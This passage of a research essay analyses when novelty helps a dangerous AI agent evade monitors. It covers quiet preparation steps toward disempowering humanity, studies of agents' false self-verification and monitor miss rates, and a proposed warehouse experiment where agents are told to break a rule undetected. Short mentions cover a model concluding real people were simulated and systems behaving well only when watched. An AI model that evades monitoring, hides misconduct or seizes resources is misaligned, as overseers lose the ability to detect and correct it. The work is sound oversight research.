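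The reassuring reading holds when the agent gets few attempts, people notice its failures, and novelty makes a plan much less likely to work without making it much harder to detect. A public seizure of power probably meets the first two conditions, and simple alerts and permissions can help with the third. The worrying reading holds when the agent can fail unnoticed and learn from its failures, and a monitor that people rely on heavily does much worse on new plans. Breaking into poorly monitored computer systems comes closest to this case. In either case, failed plans can do serious harm, and *p* doesn't include that harm.

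A plan to disempower humanity would probably begin with quiet steps that the agent could repeat, perhaps to gather money, computing power and access, and end with a public step that it could try only once. Weak monitoring would help the agent most during the preparation, but unreliable self-checking would hurt it most in the final step. Which effect mattered more would depend on how much of the final step's risk the agent could remove beforehand, and on whether defenders noticed the preparations in time to stop them.

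## Which measurements would settle the disagreement?

Novelty can either help or hinder a dangerous agent, depending on which invented numbers we use. Real numbers would have to come from five measurements, and the two readings predict different results for each.

| What to measure | Result that favours the reassuring reading | Result that favours the worrying reading |
|---|---|---|
| How the false acceptance rate of the agent's own checking changes with novelty | It rises steeply | It hardly rises |
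| How much success on new tasks depends on feedback | Success is low even with feedback, or needs a great many trials | A few trials restore most of the success that agents lose without feedback |
| How the monitor's miss rate changes on the same tasks | It hardly rises | It rises steeply |
| Whether the agent and the monitor err on the same cases | The monitor mostly misses plans that fail anyway | The monitor misses plans that work at least as often |
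| How all of this changes from one model generation to the next | Monitors improve on new tasks at least as fast as agents do | Agents improve faster, or monitors get worse |

A steep rise in false acceptances would not establish the reassuring reading, because it is also consistent with the worrying one. But if agents judged new plans as well as familiar ones, the reassuring reading would have no basis. An agent that performs the same with and without feedback may be failing both times or succeeding both times, and success without feedback would be the worst result for defenders.

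Average success and miss rates don't show how many rule-breaking plans both reach the goal and go undetected. Suppose agents break a rule in 100 runs on new tasks, 40 of these runs reach the goal, and the monitor misses 50. If all the misses are failed plans, no rule-breaking plan succeeds undetected. If the monitor misses half of the successful plans and half of the failed ones, 20 do. If it misses every successful plan, 40 do. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record for each run whether the plan reached the goal and whether the monitor caught it.

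### What researchers have measured so far

An agent's own checking is probably the easiest of the five to measure. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. They rebuilt the computer's state at the point when each agent first had a complete solution, then ran the official test on it to compare the agent's verdict with the truth. The agents nearly always checked their work, but they caught only 61% of wrong solutions, so their false acceptance rate was close to 40%. Only 52% of the solutions that passed their checks were right. This single false acceptance rate, from one set of tasks, doesn't show how the rate changes with novelty.

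Other researchers have scored an agent and an outside monitor on the same runs. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 361 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer while a monitor looked for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and talk of trying a different approach. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares an agent's claims that it finished retail tasks with a separate verifier's verdicts.

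*Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) has the closest existing design. The researchers had AI agents write programs for several jobs, such as playing arcade games or compiling daily reports, along with checks that should detect when something went wrong. Once the programs scored well, the researchers changed the environment and let the programs run alone. One program played Seaquest, a game about a submarine that rescues divers, and checked that reaching a diver added one to the number on board. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached one, so the check never produced a result and rescues fell to zero without an alarm.

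| Study | Failures | Agent claimed success or its checks raised no alarm | Monitor missed | Monitor's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 71 | 90% | 58% | 7% of successful runs |
| *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* | 137 | 96% | 39% | 17% of correct runs |
| Cao and colleagues, Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 5% | 69% of changes that the program coped with |
| Cao and colleagues, daily reports | 28 | 89% | 61% | 40% of changes that the program coped with |

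In all four rows, the monitor missed a smaller share of failures than the agent did. The 5% in Seaquest is less impressive than it looks, because that monitor mostly detected change, harmful or not.

These figures are weak evidence of how much the errors overlap, because the agents recognised so few of their failures. In the retail tasks, the agent wrongly claimed success in 131 of 137 failures, and the verifier missed 54. Both therefore had to be wrong in between 48 and 54 cases, however their errors were related, and the actual number was 48. A better test would have the agent report how confident it is, so that its answers vary more.

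Studies of AI judges give some reason to expect an agent's errors to overlap with its monitor's. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The correlation was higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of judging model. However, both studies compare judges with one another, not an agent with its monitor.

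The best evidence on changes between generations comes from Li (2026), *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. Li kept three AI judges unchanged while they assessed software fixes from 35 versions of a coding agent, most of them built on different models. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed fixes from more capable versions, even on the same tasks. Eight versions of another agent showed the same pattern. This could mean that a monitor becomes less reliable if its developer upgrades only the agent. But a more capable agent's failed fixes may simply be closer to correct, and the judges were looking for mistakes, not for harm.

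The evidence has the largest gaps for two of the five measurements. No published study appears to show how much agents' success on new tasks drops when feedback is removed, or how a monitor's miss rate for forbidden acts changes across graded levels of novelty. Cao and colleagues came close to the first measurement. When they called the agent Codex back without telling it what had changed, it repaired 161 of 169 failures that had not set off an alarm. But Codex could test its repairs in the changed environment, and the study had no comparison group that couldn't.

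### One experiment for all five

Researchers could fill these gaps with harmless tasks. In one such task, an agent could direct robots to deliver crates in a simulated warehouse with hidden rules. For example, a door may open only when two crates on a scale weigh the same, or a conveyor belt may reverse after every tenth delivery. One explicit instruction forbids the agent to take anything from another company's storeroom, which often offers the shortest route to the goal.

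An exact program reads the true state of the simulation and records whether the agent reached the goal and whether it took anything from the storeroom. Only the experimenters see these verdicts. The agent sees what a worker in the warehouse would see, such as whether a door opened. Each run has four steps:

1. The agent reads a description of the warehouse and writes five complete plans. For each one it estimates the chance that the plan will work and the chance that it breaks the instruction.
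2. The exact program tries all five plans in copies of the warehouse, out of the agent's sight. The share of failing plans that the agent rated as likely to work is its false acceptance rate.
3. The experimenters assign the run at random to one of three conditions. With no feedback, the agent's preferred plan runs to the end unseen. With limited feedback, the agent may try and observe ten actions, and a visible accident ends the run. With free feedback, it may experiment and start again as often as its computing budget allows.
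4. A monitor reads the complete record of the run and gives it a suspicion score.

Tests with limited feedback matter most for the dispute, since an agent with a dangerous plan could probably run some trials but not unlimited ones. The experimenters should also vary whether the agent can see that it has reached its goal. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) finds that false claims of success made up 45% to 48% of failures in simulated airline and retail work, where only the agent could change the records, but 3% in telecom work, where a simulated customer could check the result. The tasks also differed in other ways. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a separate AI judge made no errors on a task where success was visible, while the agent accepted everything when it judged its own work.

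Instructions can greatly change the results. Cao and colleagues found that new Codex programs for Seaquest missed 69% of failures under the standard instructions, but 6% once a paragraph explained that only a failed check would call the agent back. Three other models still missed most failures after the same explanation. Researchers should therefore tell the warehouse agents what their verdicts are for. Otherwise they may mistake a lack of effort for a lack of ability.

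Measuring the monitor's miss rate requires enough runs in which the agent breaks the instruction. The experimenters would therefore give some agents ordinary instructions and order others to use the storeroom without attracting attention. They would report the two groups separately, because the second shows how well the monitor works but not how often agents misbehave by choice. In half of the warehouses, the storeroom would belong to the agent's own company, so a monitor that flags every storeroom visit would raise many false alarms.

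The experimenters would set the alarm threshold on familiar, harmless runs and keep it fixed, as a real defender must when something new happens. They would then report false alarms as well as misses at each level of novelty. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), elaborate records of how an AI had done its work made some AI overseers reject correct work, but did not make overseers miss more errors. A test that counted only misses would overlook those mistaken rejections.

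To compare generations, the experimenters would pair every agent with every monitor. Three generations of each would give nine pairs, which would show whether a change comes from the agent, the monitor or both. The warehouses would have to be new each time, because developers may have trained the latest models on earlier warehouses, and older models would have to attempt the new ones too.

### Deciding what counts as new

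A task can't count as new just because models fail on it. If it did, the claim that models fail on new tasks would be true by definition. The experimenters have to grade novelty before any model attempts the tasks, using only facts about the tasks and about what the models have practised on. Suppose the agent and the monitor first practise on one set of warehouses:

| Level | How a test warehouse differs from the practice set |
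|---|---|
| 0 | Only the layout is different |
| 1 | Known rules occur together for the first time |
| 2 | One rule is new |
| 3 | All the rules are new |

New rules might also be harder. To separate novelty from difficulty, the experimenters could write two sets of rules, A and B, let half of the models practise on A and half on B, and test them all on both. Each task would then be familiar to one half and new to the other, so differences in difficulty would cancel out when the results are averaged over both halves. If models wrongly accepted an average of 10% of failing plans on the set they practised and 30% on the other, the difference of 20 percentage points would come from novelty.

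A company could also train its agents and monitors on different tasks, in which case the assumption in both readings that novelty affects the two together may not hold. The most worrying combination is a task that is familiar to the agent but new to the monitor, because the agent then loses no performance and the monitor may lose a lot.

Outsiders don't know what the training data of leading commercial models contain. Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, used dates to handle a similar problem in mathematics. They collected 110 questions that were still open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. A question counts as new for a given model only if it was solved after that model's training cutoff and no related model supplied the key idea. The second condition matters because AI systems supplied the key mathematics for 55 of the 110.

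Internet access can undo this precaution. Yao and colleagues tested seven agents on a subset of 40 solved questions. One agent found 27 solutions with internet access, while none found more than 7 without it. Of the agents' 181 successes with internet access, 167 came from attempts that had fetched a published solution. The warehouse agents would therefore have to work offline.

Who writes the new conditions also matters. In Seaquest, the programs' own checks missed 39% of failures under nine changes that Cao and colleagues wrote themselves, but 59% under changes written by people who had seen neither the programs nor their results. The experimenters should likewise leave the new rules to people who don't know which models will be tested under them or how those models tend to fail.

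### How many runs are enough?

Suppose that a monitor flags all of *n* rule-breaking runs. Its true miss rate *p* may still be above zero, because the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So

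*p* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of rule-breaking runs, the experimenters need to test it on about 300 such runs with no misses, or about 470 with one miss.

The number of runs needed to compare levels of novelty depends on how often the monitor misses violations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, experimenters need about 200 rule-breaking runs at each level of novelty. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, they need about 2,300. Very good monitors are therefore the hardest to test, although an agent would gain the most if one of them became less reliable.

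All of these numbers assume independent cases. Three hundred runs in one warehouse come nowhere near that, because a monitor's mistakes tend to repeat. In Seaquest, five changes accounted for 187 of the 295 failures that Cao and colleagues recorded. If *n* cases fall into groups of *m*, with a correlation *r* between the errors within a group, they are worth roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent cases. With the correlation of 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues measured, ten judges are worth about 3.5. If the same correlation held between runs, 300 runs spread over 30 warehouses would be worth about 104, and the upper bound would rise from 1% to about 3%. If all 300 took place in one warehouse, they would be worth fewer than five. More warehouses would therefore do much more good than more runs in each.

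Experimenters can't write hundreds of truly unprecedented plans. If they wrote 300 variations on a new plan, most would be close copies. If they wrote ten plans with nothing in common and the monitor caught them all, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%. The experiment can show how the miss rate changes across the levels of novelty it includes, but people would have to extrapolate to more novel plans. If the miss rate rose from 2% to 4% to 8% over successive levels, it might reach 16% at the next level, or the curve might flatten or jump.

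### From harmless tasks to dangerous plans

Some results from a warehouse experiment should carry over to other settings better than others. If agents gain a lot from ten trials in an unfamiliar warehouse, they would probably gain from a few trials on an unfamiliar computer network too, because both depend on a general ability to learn from results. Neither task shows how well an agent predicts what a government will do. The monitor's exact miss rate is less likely to carry over. The experiment might overstate it, because a ban on using one storeroom is an arbitrary rule, whereas a monitor may have seen thousands of descriptions of theft. But an agent with a real and harmful aim might put more effort into concealment than one following an experimenter's orders, in which case the real miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

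The experiment would provide the least evidence about whether agents choose to cause harm. Mythos 5 reasoned its way to the false conclusion that real people were simulated. The people in the warehouse would actually be simulated, so an agent that breaks a rule there may be treating the rule as part of a game.

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) discuss the general problem in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) based on three workshops and 87 papers. They note that most tests before release are run in controlled environments, which can't reproduce the variety of real use, and that some models have detected when they were being tested. They also list deceptive behaviour as a barrier to monitoring, because a system might behave well only while it expects to be watched. They collect what practitioners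 and researchers have described, but don't estimate how large any of these effects are.

Nobody can calculate a monitor's miss rate without *ground truth*, the correct verdict on each case. In a simulation, an exact program supplies these verdicts. In real use, such labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", according to a paper that Rao and colleagues quote. Suppose that a company's monitor raises 1,000 alarms in a year and investigators confirm 50 of them. The company's records would look the same whether the monitor missed 5 other harmful acts, a miss rate of 9%, or 500, a miss rate of 91%.

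The company could ask people to review a random sample of the runs that raised no alarm, which works for common problems but not for rare ones. If one unflagged run in 23,500 contained a break-in, about the rate at which Anthropic found breaches in its own tests, reviewers would have to read 23,500 records on average to find one, and they might not recognise it. The company could instead hide staged violations among real runs and count how many the monitor catches. It would then know which runs contained the staged violations, but it could only test for kinds of harm that somebody had thought of.

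Researchers could partly check the simulation by running several monitors on records of real incidents and seeing whether those that did best in the warehouse also do best on the records. But there are still very few known incidents to test on. Even if a monitor flagged all six breaches that Anthropic found, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 39%, and higher in practice because four of the six involved the same organisation.
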